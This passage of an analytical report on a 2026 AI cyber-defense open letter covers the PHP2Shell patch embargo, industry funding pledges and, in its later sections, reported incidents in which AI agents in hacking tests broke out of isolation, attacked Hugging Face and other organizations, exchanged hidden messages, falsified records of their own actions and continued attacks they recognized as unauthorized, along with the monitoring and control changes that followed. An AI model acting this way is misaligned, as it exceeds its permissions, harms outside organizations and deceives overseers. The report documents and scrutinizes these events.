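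Fixing the problem then became the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security. The plan was to give the patches privately to the largest web hosts and to software distributors, so that they could protect most of the web before attackers learned anything. This kind of agreed silence is called an embargo. It came apart in the last few days:

- **17 October:** A decoy server run by Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell, four days before the patches came out, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported.
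- **20 October:** The flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept spreading after it deleted the original.
- **21 October, early:** The software company Chainguard released versions containing the fix before the agreed time, according to the foundation, so attackers could study it while most users had nothing to install. Chainguard didn't respond to Greig's request for comment.
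- **21 October, later:** PHP released the patches, a day earlier than planned.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

By the morning of 26 October, decoy servers and sensors run by a lab in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of Perplexity recorded only 35 successful attacks, all on decoys set up to make the attack easy. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said that reliable attacks on servers in general weren't happening.

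Reports after those first five days were worse. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network connected to the US government. A week later, the headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described a new attack that "ravages servers". Some caution is reasonable with early reports, since Palo Alto Networks had already withdrawn a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in. On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

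### How many systems got the fix

The case also produced some numbers on patching, although they cover websites and ordinary servers. Hospitals and OT would probably look worse.

Qualys, a company that scans its customers' systems for flaws, found that only 199,000 of about 156 million PHP installations (about 0.13%) had the patch within 12 hours, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026). Because 12 hours is so short, the figure mostly shows that owners don't react instantly, even to a widely reported emergency.

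*Qualys offers free help after PHP2Shell flaw disclosure* (Sugue, 2026) reports a more worrying figure from Qualys, that more than 70% of PHP installations may never receive a patch, mainly because they run versions the PHP project no longer supports. When these installations are excluded, the share patched within 12 hours rises to only about 0.4%.

Greig reports two lower estimates of the unpatchable share. The security research group Cisco Talos put it at roughly 50% of vulnerable systems. VirusTotal, a service that analyzes suspicious files and sites, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or 15%, were on unsupported versions. Qualys counts software packages on its customers' machines, and one machine can hold several, while VirusTotal counts addresses. VirusTotal's 15% is a minimum because it can't identify a server as out of date if the server doesn't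 reveal its version. Some Linux distributors also write their own fixes for old versions, so the true share could be lower than Qualys's figure.

VirusTotal also found that only 85,000 addresses, under 2%, were running the newest PHP releases available just before the emergency. Many of the others may have hidden their version number, but the low share still suggests that keeping PHP fully up to date was unusual.

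AI-assisted discovery led to published fixes for these two flaws, but it's much harder to tell how common that is. The thousands of flaws that CPPPE credits to Mythos are a count of what the model found, not of what owners have since repaired. PHP's own records give a rough idea of the work between discovery and repair. From July to mid-October, its security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a small group of volunteers and contractors does this work. Their time limits how quickly owners can get a patch, however fast AI finds flaws.

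### Whose side does the PHP case support?

OpenAI saw the discovery of the flaws as a success, saying that frontier AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*). As far as anyone knows, this is true. Calif and OpenAI reported the flaws on 11 August, and the first known attack attempt came on 17 October, so defenders had a 67-day head start.

How much this shows about the defenders' window depends on how the attackers learned of the flaw. If they found it independently, perhaps with AI of their own, the window was about two months long and PHP's developers used all of it to write the patch. If somebody leaked or stole the details, the 67 days are little evidence of how far behind attackers' models are, and the lesson is more about keeping vulnerabilities secret. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, mentions both possibilities. Amazon said it couldn't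 tell how the information had got out.

The AI-assisted audit also helped in a way that the letter's argument leaves out. PHP's developers had known of a possible problem since 2024, but they had not agreed on a fix, and they had no reason to hurry until Calif's working attack gave them one. So AI can sometimes speed up remediation too, by proving that a flaw is dangerous enough to justify an awkward repair. The same kind of proof might sway a plant manager deciding whether to stop production.

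Distributing patches privately also seems to have done some good. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, wrote on the first day that the process had broken down at the critical moment. Whittaker, writing nine days later, thought that the embargo had largely held and had probably saved many servers. He knew by then that no immediate wave of mass hacking had followed. But he also thought "we got lucky", because these flaws were hard to exploit. That difficulty was probably temporary, since the security firm Trail of Bits had a private attack that its chief executive said worked against standard configurations.

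The timing is the strongest point for Gallagher's side. The report came 12 days after Calif's audit began, and the public patch came 71 days after that. This was a favorable case, with full-time staff, help from several large companies and a patch that most owners could install without stopping a factory. Even so, getting from the report to the patch took about six times as long as the discovery, and a water utility with one IT employee isn't likely to do better.

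Compensating controls were also weaker here than in the worked example. Barnes (2026) reported in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that, according to the PHP team, there were no complete mitigations. A public website has to accept requests from strangers, so its owner can't simply disconnect it from the internet. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell Virtual Patching* (2026) offered owners a way to filter out known attacks while they tested the update, but such a filter can miss new ones. Qualys gave its customers a partial stopgap and warned them that controls of this kind "do not remove the flaw". This counts less against the letter because most OT doesn't need to be open to the public.

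On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one of them was due to an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Earlier that day, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) had described a flaw that became public two days after the October patches and still had no patch. For almost four weeks, owners could do everything the signatories asked, installing every update on the day it came out, and still be running software with a publicly known critical flaw.

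Gallagher also told SC Media UK that the PHP2Shell flaws would have a very long tail and that new ways of exploiting them would keep appearing for many months. A later count of the same 156 million installations would test this. If most still lack the fix in spring 2027, it will be hard to argue that patching is "glacial" only at power stations and waterworks.

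## The objection that the letter commits no one to anything

Hospitals and water utilities need money and staff to fix their systems faster, and the signatories didn't promise them any. Sabin wrote in the earliest report on the letter that the signatories "didn't make any commitments, deadlines or specific investments". That's true of the text, but it's less clear how much that matters, because OpenAI announced a $1 billion program for defenders a week after the letter came out, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already made smaller pledges before it.

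### How the observation spread

Sabin made the point in one sentence near the end of the article, under the label "Yes, but". SiliconANGLE repeated it that evening and credited Axios, but changed the list of what the letter lacks to deadlines, spending pledges and "measurable targets". Sabin hadn't mentioned targets, so SiliconANGLE seems to have added that item itself, and it was correct. Marcus Schuler of Implicator.ai, an AI news site, then put the lack of commitments in the summary line of an article on the letter.

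At least two of these three reports therefore come from one reporter's reading of the letter. That hardly matters, since anyone can check a 700-word letter in a few minutes. SecurityWeek's staff apparently read it differently, because their headline called it a "pledge".

### What the signatories agreed to

The signatories write "we propose", "we call on" and "what we think needs to happen next". They never write "we will". The specific requests are all instructions to a type of organization, and they leave out most of what someone would need to check whether anybody had followed them:

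- **Money.** Frontier AI companies should provide "significant funding", but there's no sum, no date and no indication of which company should pay what. Governments should "fund cyber defense", also without a figure.
- **Progress.** The signatories set no targets or starting values for their three measures of progress, and they don't ask anyone to collect the numbers.
- **Joining.** The sign-up note sets no condition except approval by OpenAI.

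The letter also addresses its requests largely to its own signatories. It lists requests for security companies and for frontier AI companies, and companies from both groups signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all signed, are among the frontier AI companies asked for "significant funding", and any of them could have named an amount. Of the four groups the letter addresses, only governments have no signatory.

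The signatories' own forecast strengthens the criticism. If organizations have only months to prepare and the request has no deadline, a good part of that time could pass before anyone noticed that nobody was acting on it.

### Access that can disappear

Schuler also reported a case that shows why the terms of an offer matter. Eight days before the letter, five researchers outside the US and Europe lost access to Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's program for vetted defenders. OpenAI called the loss of access a technical issue.

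OpenAI introduced two tiers of Daybreak on 10 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work. Daybreak Red adds specialized models for more sensitive jobs.

The two are very different in practice. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company described an internal test of how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login check. The results were:

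| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On this test, Blue access makes almost no difference. It could still be useful to a small water utility, which mostly needs help reviewing settings and deciding what to patch first, jobs the test doesn't cover. But defenders sometimes need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, as Calif did with PHP. The letter's phrase "responsible model access" could mean either tier.

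Some of the affected users described losing access in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). The first poster had used the program for more than a month before losing access without notice. Support staff confirmed a technical issue that affected "a limited number of users" and told the poster to apply again. The new application was marked ineligible, and support then said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. Two more users reported similar experiences, and one of them said the loss occurred on 19 August.

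The three people complaining are anonymous and don't say where they live, so the thread can't confirm the geographical pattern that Schuler reported. A technical fault could explain the whole episode if it also broke the second round of checks. OpenAI may instead have changed who was eligible, or originally approved these people by mistake. Support called the second result "definitive", which is weak evidence for either of these explanations over a technical fault.

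Whatever the cause, the users had no warning and no effective way to appeal. A hospital that relied on one of these programs for its defenses would want to know how much notice it would get before losing access. The signatories could have promised some notice without spending any money.

### Is it fair to expect commitments from such a broad group?

The obvious reply is that a coalition this broad can only agree on general terms. The signatories include a carmaker, several banks, a ride-hailing company and a company that makes design software. A spending commitment that would be trivial for Google could be impossible for a small startup, and lawyers at more than 100 organizations would have needed to approve any binding sentence. Given the forecast, a vague letter in August may well have been better than a precise one in December, if those were the options. A general letter can also help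 a security chief who wants more staff, by showing the board that Visa and Microsoft signed the same request.

It's hard to find anyone who defended the letter exactly this way. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) comes closest, since its headline describes the $1 billion program as OpenAI backing up its words.

The reply explains why there was no common budget, but not why there were no commitments at all. In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched a voluntary "Secure by Design" pledge with 68 software makers. They agreed to work toward seven goals, such as getting rid of default passwords, and to show measurable progress within a year. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM and Microsoft signed both the pledge and the 2026 letter. The pledge wasn't legally binding either, and its signers had more in common than a bank and an AI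 startup do, but it suggests that dozens of companies can agree on commitments that can be checked.

OpenAI could also have offered two levels of support. Every signatory would have endorsed the principles, and any who were willing could have added their own promise next to their name without the others having to agree to it.

### Pledges from before the letter

The other half of the reply is that signatories had already made promises elsewhere. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI committed $10 million to cyber defense in API credits, which pay for using a company's models through other software. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its Mythos Preview model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Two days before the letter, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber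 Defense* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also set up a Defender Advantage Fund, worth $35 million in Claude credits, for open-source developers who fix vulnerabilities.

Together these come to at most $149 million, assuming the new fund is separate from the earlier $100 million. Only the $4 million was donated as money. The rest was use of the companies' own models, which helps find flaws but can't be used to pay a plant's engineers to work through a maintenance stop.

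Sabin's sentence is only about the letter and doesn't claim that nobody had promised anything. But the earlier pledges give the letter's defenders little support, because they were made before the letter and didn't depend on it. They also don't show what the other hundred or so signatories would do.

### OpenAI's $1 billion

On 3 September, one week after the letter, OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI committed $1 billion, about seven times as much as the earlier pledges combined. It also gave the kind of detail that the letter lacks:

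- **Who should benefit:** operators of water systems and electric grids come first, alongside state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that the program would start with US operators and expand to partner countries within weeks.
- **When:** OpenAI wants defenders to use up the subsidy within six months, which means by early March 2027.
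- **Hands-on help:** OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which gives thousands of US public bodies threat intelligence and help during incidents. The pilot combines access to models with guided training.
- **Products:** partner companies announced more than 35 products and services that use OpenAI's cyber models.

Within a week, the objection no longer applied to one signatory, OpenAI. Its funding announcement is also the only later step clearly linked to the letter. In it, OpenAI mentioned the letter's call for collective action "last week" and presented the money as its own contribution.

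That doesn't mean the letter caused the pledge. A billion-dollar program with dozens of partner products and a pilot at a national organization must have taken more than seven days to prepare. OpenAI most likely planned the two together. If so, it probably knew in August that it would soon commit a large sum and saved the news for its own event. The letter's lack of commitments then looks less like reluctance to pay, at least on OpenAI's part.

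It's unclear how much of OpenAI's $1 billion is cash. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* described it as "credit against OpenAI's own products". OpenAI says in one place that the $1 billion covers subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, but in another calls it "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access". If most of it is access, the cost to OpenAI depends on what it spends to run the models, which may be far below its normal price. "Subsidized" also leaves open whether a utility gets the service free or at a discount.

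For a defender, the more important question is how much of it an organization can use. Some rough arithmetic:

- Spending $1 billion in six months means about $5.5 million a day.
- Divided among the 2,000 organizations and workspaces that OpenAI had already approved for Daybreak, it would be $500,000 each.
- Divided among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the US, it would be $20,000 each, with nothing left for anyone else.

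Even $20,000 can buy a great deal of automated searching. A utility with one IT employee would probably run out of time to deal with the findings long before it ran out of credit. Organizations with large security teams can spend the credit fastest, but they need the subsidy least. OpenAI says it will give priority to defenders with few resources, but a target based on consumption gives it some incentive to favor those with more.

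Consumption is also an odd target given the letter, whose signatories had suggested measuring progress by organizations protected, speed of containment and whether fixes work. OpenAI could meet its six-month target without progress on any of these. The closest figure in its announcement to a count of organizations protected is the 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, but approval doesn't show that an organization is protected, and the users OpenAI singles out are security companies, defense organizations and law enforcement. OpenAI also reported that the participants in a utilities meeting that week together serve more than half of the US population. Help Net Security commented that this figure "measures the utilities that came to a meeting", and noted that OpenAI hadn't given the size of the first MS-ISAC group.

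The best evidence that this sort of help can lead to repairs comes from a much smaller offer OpenAI had made after attacks on US water systems. It offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical assistance. OpenAI says teams used this to check their code and configurations, develop patches and confirm the fixes without interrupting water service. It doesn't say how many utilities took part or how many fixes they made, so the result is encouraging but hard to generalize from.

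Axios included a "reality check" in its report on the program, saying that services and training don't solve all of the old security problems in critical infrastructure. Many operators also need more workers who understand the physical systems they're protecting. This is roughly the objection Gallagher raised, which model credits don't address.

### Ukraine and Anthropic's engineers

Two more announcements came in the following weeks. On 23 September, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* that OpenAI would help defend Ukraine's critical infrastructure. A Ukrainian official said the government would use the tools to automate some of its cybersecurity work. According to the story's summary, OpenAI pledged Ukraine "over $1 billion" in subsidized tools and resources. This is probably the same billion OpenAI pledged on 3 September, since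 it had described that pledge as global and promised to bring in partner countries within weeks.

On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, which has two parts. The first, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, provides models, threat research and on-site engineers to the people who protect operational technology. The second, OSS Scanner, gives open-source projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models.

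*Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) presents the program as a move beyond giving defenders access to models. The program's engineers can work on site with plant staff to decide which controller to disconnect from the network first. This is much closer to the letter's "hands-on support" than a credit is, but it is also harder to expand because few engineers know both AI and industrial equipment.

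*Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) described a plan to combine Anthropic's models and engineers with the expertise of security firms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, reported 11 partners, including CrowdStrike, PwC and Hitachi. CrowdStrike and PwC signed the letter, but Hitachi, which makes equipment for power grids, isn't on the August list. Anthropic therefore reached a kind of company that was largely missing from the letter's signatories.

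Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Constantin's article also quotes a description of the systems in question as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". A company that sells AI has little reason to exaggerate AI's limits, and the description supports the view that credits alone won't be enough.

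It's doubtful that the letter led to the Cyber Mission, although the mission's on-site engineers may be a new idea. Anthropic had already said in June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that it planned to expand the project and give priority to essential infrastructure providers and maintainers of critical open-source software, the two groups the Cyber Mission serves.

The main pledges, in order:

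| Date (2026) | Pledge | Relation to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI: $10 million in API credits | Earlier |
| April | Anthropic: up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | Earlier |
| By 25 August | Anthropic: $35 million in credits for open-source developers | Earlier, by at least two days |
| 3 September | OpenAI: $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support | New, and OpenAI cites the letter, but planning probably began before it |
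| 23 September | OpenAI: partnership with Ukraine | New partner, probably the same $1 billion |
| 8 October | Anthropic: on-site engineers, threat research and free scans | New program that follows a plan from June |

Every program in the table belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic. Other signatories helped to deliver these programs, and some may have raised their own security standards since August, as the letter asks. Outsiders can't easily see such changes, and without commitments they have nothing to compare them with.

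The Calif audit that led to the PHP patches also began four weeks before the signatories called for this kind of work.

### What governments did

Much of what the signatories want depends on governments. Schuler reported no comment on the letter from CISA, the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. The lack of comment that day proves little, since agencies often decline to discuss private initiatives. Schuler's more serious point is that the government had been cutting CISA's staff. CISA is the natural agency to do much of what the signatories want from Washington, and it would have fewer people to do it.

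MS-ISAC had a similar problem when the US government stopped funding it at the end of September 2025, and it began charging for membership. The Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, signed the letter. OpenAI's pilot supports an organization the government used to fund, but a six-month subsidy from a company is less dependable than a line in the federal budget.

Some government action does match the requests, but it's hard to credit the letter with any of it:

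- The US agencies' advisory on Siemens controllers is a good example of sharing threat intelligence. It came out more than a week before the letter.
- Britain's planned £130 million for AI-based defense is the sort of funding the signatories ask for, but British officials had reasons of their own, including the Five Eyes warning they had joined in June.
- Ukraine's partnership with OpenAI is probably the closest match, because a government is bringing defensive AI to the operators of essential services. A country at war with Russia hardly needed an open letter to see the point of it.

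Water utilities also have a newer source of help, the Water Watch Center. Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, reported on 23 November that more than 100 water systems had contacted the center since it launched in August. Teale's summary connects the launch with Iran-linked cyberattacks and other technical problems, and doesn't mention the letter.

A hundred systems in three months is a reasonable start for a new organization, but it's only about 0.2% of the country's community water systems. At that rate, hearing from all of them would take more than a century. The rate will presumably rise, and the first utilities to call may have the most urgent problems. But they may also be the ones whose staff have time to call, in which case the utilities that most need help haven't called yet.

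## The reading that AI companies doubt their control of their own models

Some coverage treated the letter as a sign that AI companies were worried about controlling their models, although the letter doesn't mention that some signatories' models had broken into other organizations' systems. It's reasonable to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic were worried, but nearly all the evidence comes from other documents they published that summer.

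### Where the reading came from

On 28 August The Irish Times ran The New York Times' report under a subheading saying that the letter "signals doubt on ability to control AI models". In the report itself, Kate Conger wrote more carefully that major companies were increasingly fearful about "whether AI labs can fully control the behavior of their models".

The subheading doesn't specify who has the doubt, so a reader could easily assume it's the AI companies. Conger wrote about "major companies" in general. Most of the signatories don't train frontier models, so any fear they have would be about models trained by others.

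Conger inferred the fear from the context. Conger's next sentence describes AI labs asking governments to regulate them so that AI doesn't become more capable than the labs can control. This worry is narrower than company leaders' warnings about human extinction. Conger then lists that summer's incidents. A caption in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) also places the letter after "several recent cybersecurity breaches involving advanced AI models", but it gives only the order of events.

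### What the signatories ask about agents and monitoring

Two requests to frontier AI companies come closest to the subject: "traceable and accountable" identities for agents, and shared best practices in "continuous monitoring".

Traceable agents would have helped in July, when Hugging Face knew an AI agent had attacked it but couldn't tell whose. But the request for traceability fits ordinary business use just as well, since a bank that runs hundreds of agents wants to know which one changed a customer's record. "Continuous monitoring" could also mean either watching AI models or watching a network for intruders.

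The signatories don't ask anyone to seal off test environments, watch research models during tests, tell the victims when a model escapes, or slow development. They could have been specific. Four days after the letter, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out rules for outside organizations that test its models. Tests should have no internet access by default, testers should check this before every run, and a monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

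The request that governments "impose costs on attackers" also seems odd if the letter is about runaway models, since OpenAI would be among those penalized. The signatories presumably meant criminals and hostile states.

### The day before the letter

OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, one day before the letter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation with the research group Redwood Research the same day. Fortune published Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which covered both reports, 22 hours before Axios' story on the letter. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) came out half an hour before the Axios story.

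The timing explains why a reporter would connect the two announcements, but it doesn't show OpenAI's motive. More than 100 organizations can't approve a text overnight, so OpenAI must have been preparing the letter during the investigation. It may have wanted a constructive announcement to follow an embarrassing one, or it may have happened to finish both in the same week.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) is much better evidence. In it, the company called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", which is very close to doubting its control of its own models.

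In the same post, OpenAI predicted that other developers' models would soon have comparable capabilities, and that defenders would have to prepare for faster and better coordinated attackers. The letter makes more or less the same forecast. OpenAI cited its own models' attack as evidence for the warning on Wednesday, but left the attack out when it published the letter on Thursday. One possible reason is that a bank or a rival AI company would have been reluctant to sign a text about OpenAI's mistakes.

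### The incidents

Three large AI developers disclosed break-ins by their models within about two weeks:

| Developer | Disclosed (2026) | Who was affected | How the models got online | On the August list of signatories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face, plus four accounts on other services | They broke out through a previously unknown flaw | Yes |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organizations | A connection left open by mistake | Yes |
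| Meta | By 6 August | One unnamed company | A connection left open by mistake | No |

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for an intrusion that Hugging Face had already disclosed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous agent system and reported more than 17,000 recorded events. A later reconstruction counted roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, three days after the disclosure.

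The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

All of this resulted from an attempt to cheat on a test of hacking skill. Most of the agents already had the answer but kept going because they had wrongly concluded that the scoring system would also check how they got it. According to OpenAI, the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

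Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic described a different model in each incident, whereas Conger's report has a single Anthropic model breaking into three organizations. The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

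Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organizations by then, and neither had noticed anything. Probably nobody would have found out if Anthropic hadn't looked.

Meta disclosed much less. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside company that runs cybersecurity tests. The article also cites a report by The Information that the model had altered the victim's internal environment. Fortune (2026) also obtained confirmation from Meta. Irregular, which had also run the Anthropic tests, told Reuters in a story carried by The News that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". The Anthropic and Meta cases therefore shouldn't count as two independent signs that models are getting harder to control.

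### Human error or loss of control?

On NPR, Huo (2026) called the Meta case "basically human error". That seems fair for the open connection, since the models had been instructed to hack something and people had failed to make sure they could reach only test targets.

Human error doesn't explain what some of the models did next. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 continued an attack after recognizing that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

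Anthropic's account of its incidents changed over the month. On 30 July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a model during a test. On 31 August it also named two alignment issues, meaning ways in which the models' behavior departed from what their developers want. The models explained away evidence that they had reached the real internet, and they would do harm to finish a narrow task. This later account is closer to the Irish Times subheading, which had already been published.

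The OpenAI case is the strongest evidence of a control problem, because the models themselves got past the barriers. Some agents described the attack as unauthorized in their written reasoning and then continued with it, though others refused to take part.

But OpenAI was running these models without the protections it gives its customers. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual setup, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. Still, the claim that AI labs can't control their models is too broad, because the evidence is mainly about research models and tests with reduced safeguards,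 not the chatbot that a hospital might use.

People at OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, a team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team fixed the immediate problem and testing resumed. The managers handling the outage didn't know about the messages.

Anthropic has tested whether flawed training exercises could explain this kind of behavior. It trained a model on 80 exercises that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. This suggests that better training exercises would help, but Anthropic admitted that it hadn't managed to remove all the flawed ones.

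### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made several changes before the letter came out:

- It shut down and restricted access to the research model that had led the attack.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold.
- It began requiring monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
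- For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- It expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

The pause is fairly good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously, because delaying a large training run is expensive. Anthropic also paused some tests and training, and wrote that the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. The letter does not mention either company's pause or Anthropic's statement.

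### What METR found and what it couldn't check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) made the incident look much bigger. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. This matters for control because developers rely on these records to see what a model did.

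The investigation had some serious limits:

- **Time.** Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out.
- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first signs in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster.
- **Analysis.** There was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.
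- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove non-public information. METR wrote that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the work. It also disclosed that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure also shows the weakness of letting the company under investigation decide whether there will be another investigation.

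Anthropic later agreed to broader terms with METR for its own incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

### Letters from Congress and the states

On 3 August, well before the letter, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that the company may have broken state and federal law. They also asked it to stop hacking tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely.

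Developers use the tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. They would lose that information if they stopped testing, though the demand that they stop is understandable. Anthropic instead paused its tests, added controls and started again.

On 7 August, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta with concerns about its containment and monitoring. Three days later, Representative Greg Casar (2026) and 28 other members of Congress asked OpenAI to release its logs and answer 23 questions, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission.

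OpenAI replied on 31 August, four days after the letter, and pointed to its conference presentation, its blog post and the outside investigations. Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" in a second letter on 2 September. OpenAI hadn't released the logs, and Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute. The complaint about scope is strong, since METR had listed the same gaps. Publishing everything would be harder to justify, because raw logs of a real attack can expose the victims, which is the reason Anthropic gave for withholding most of its own transcripts. But OpenAI could have answered a question like "how many times?" without publishing any logs.

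A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI with new allegations. Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently written by OpenAI agents using it to communicate. He also wrote that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as "less monitorable". If so, OpenAI released a model that is harder to monitor less than a week after signing a request to share best practices in monitoring. Blumenthal has a bill that would require independent audits, so the incident helps his case.

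These letters show that officials doubted the companies' control, which is different from the companies doubting it themselves. They also show how much depended on voluntary disclosure.

### The EU's inquiry

The European Commission has more power to demand answers. Its AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

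*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, with some arguing that the act's exemption for research applies. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, which probably helps that argument. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, was also involved.

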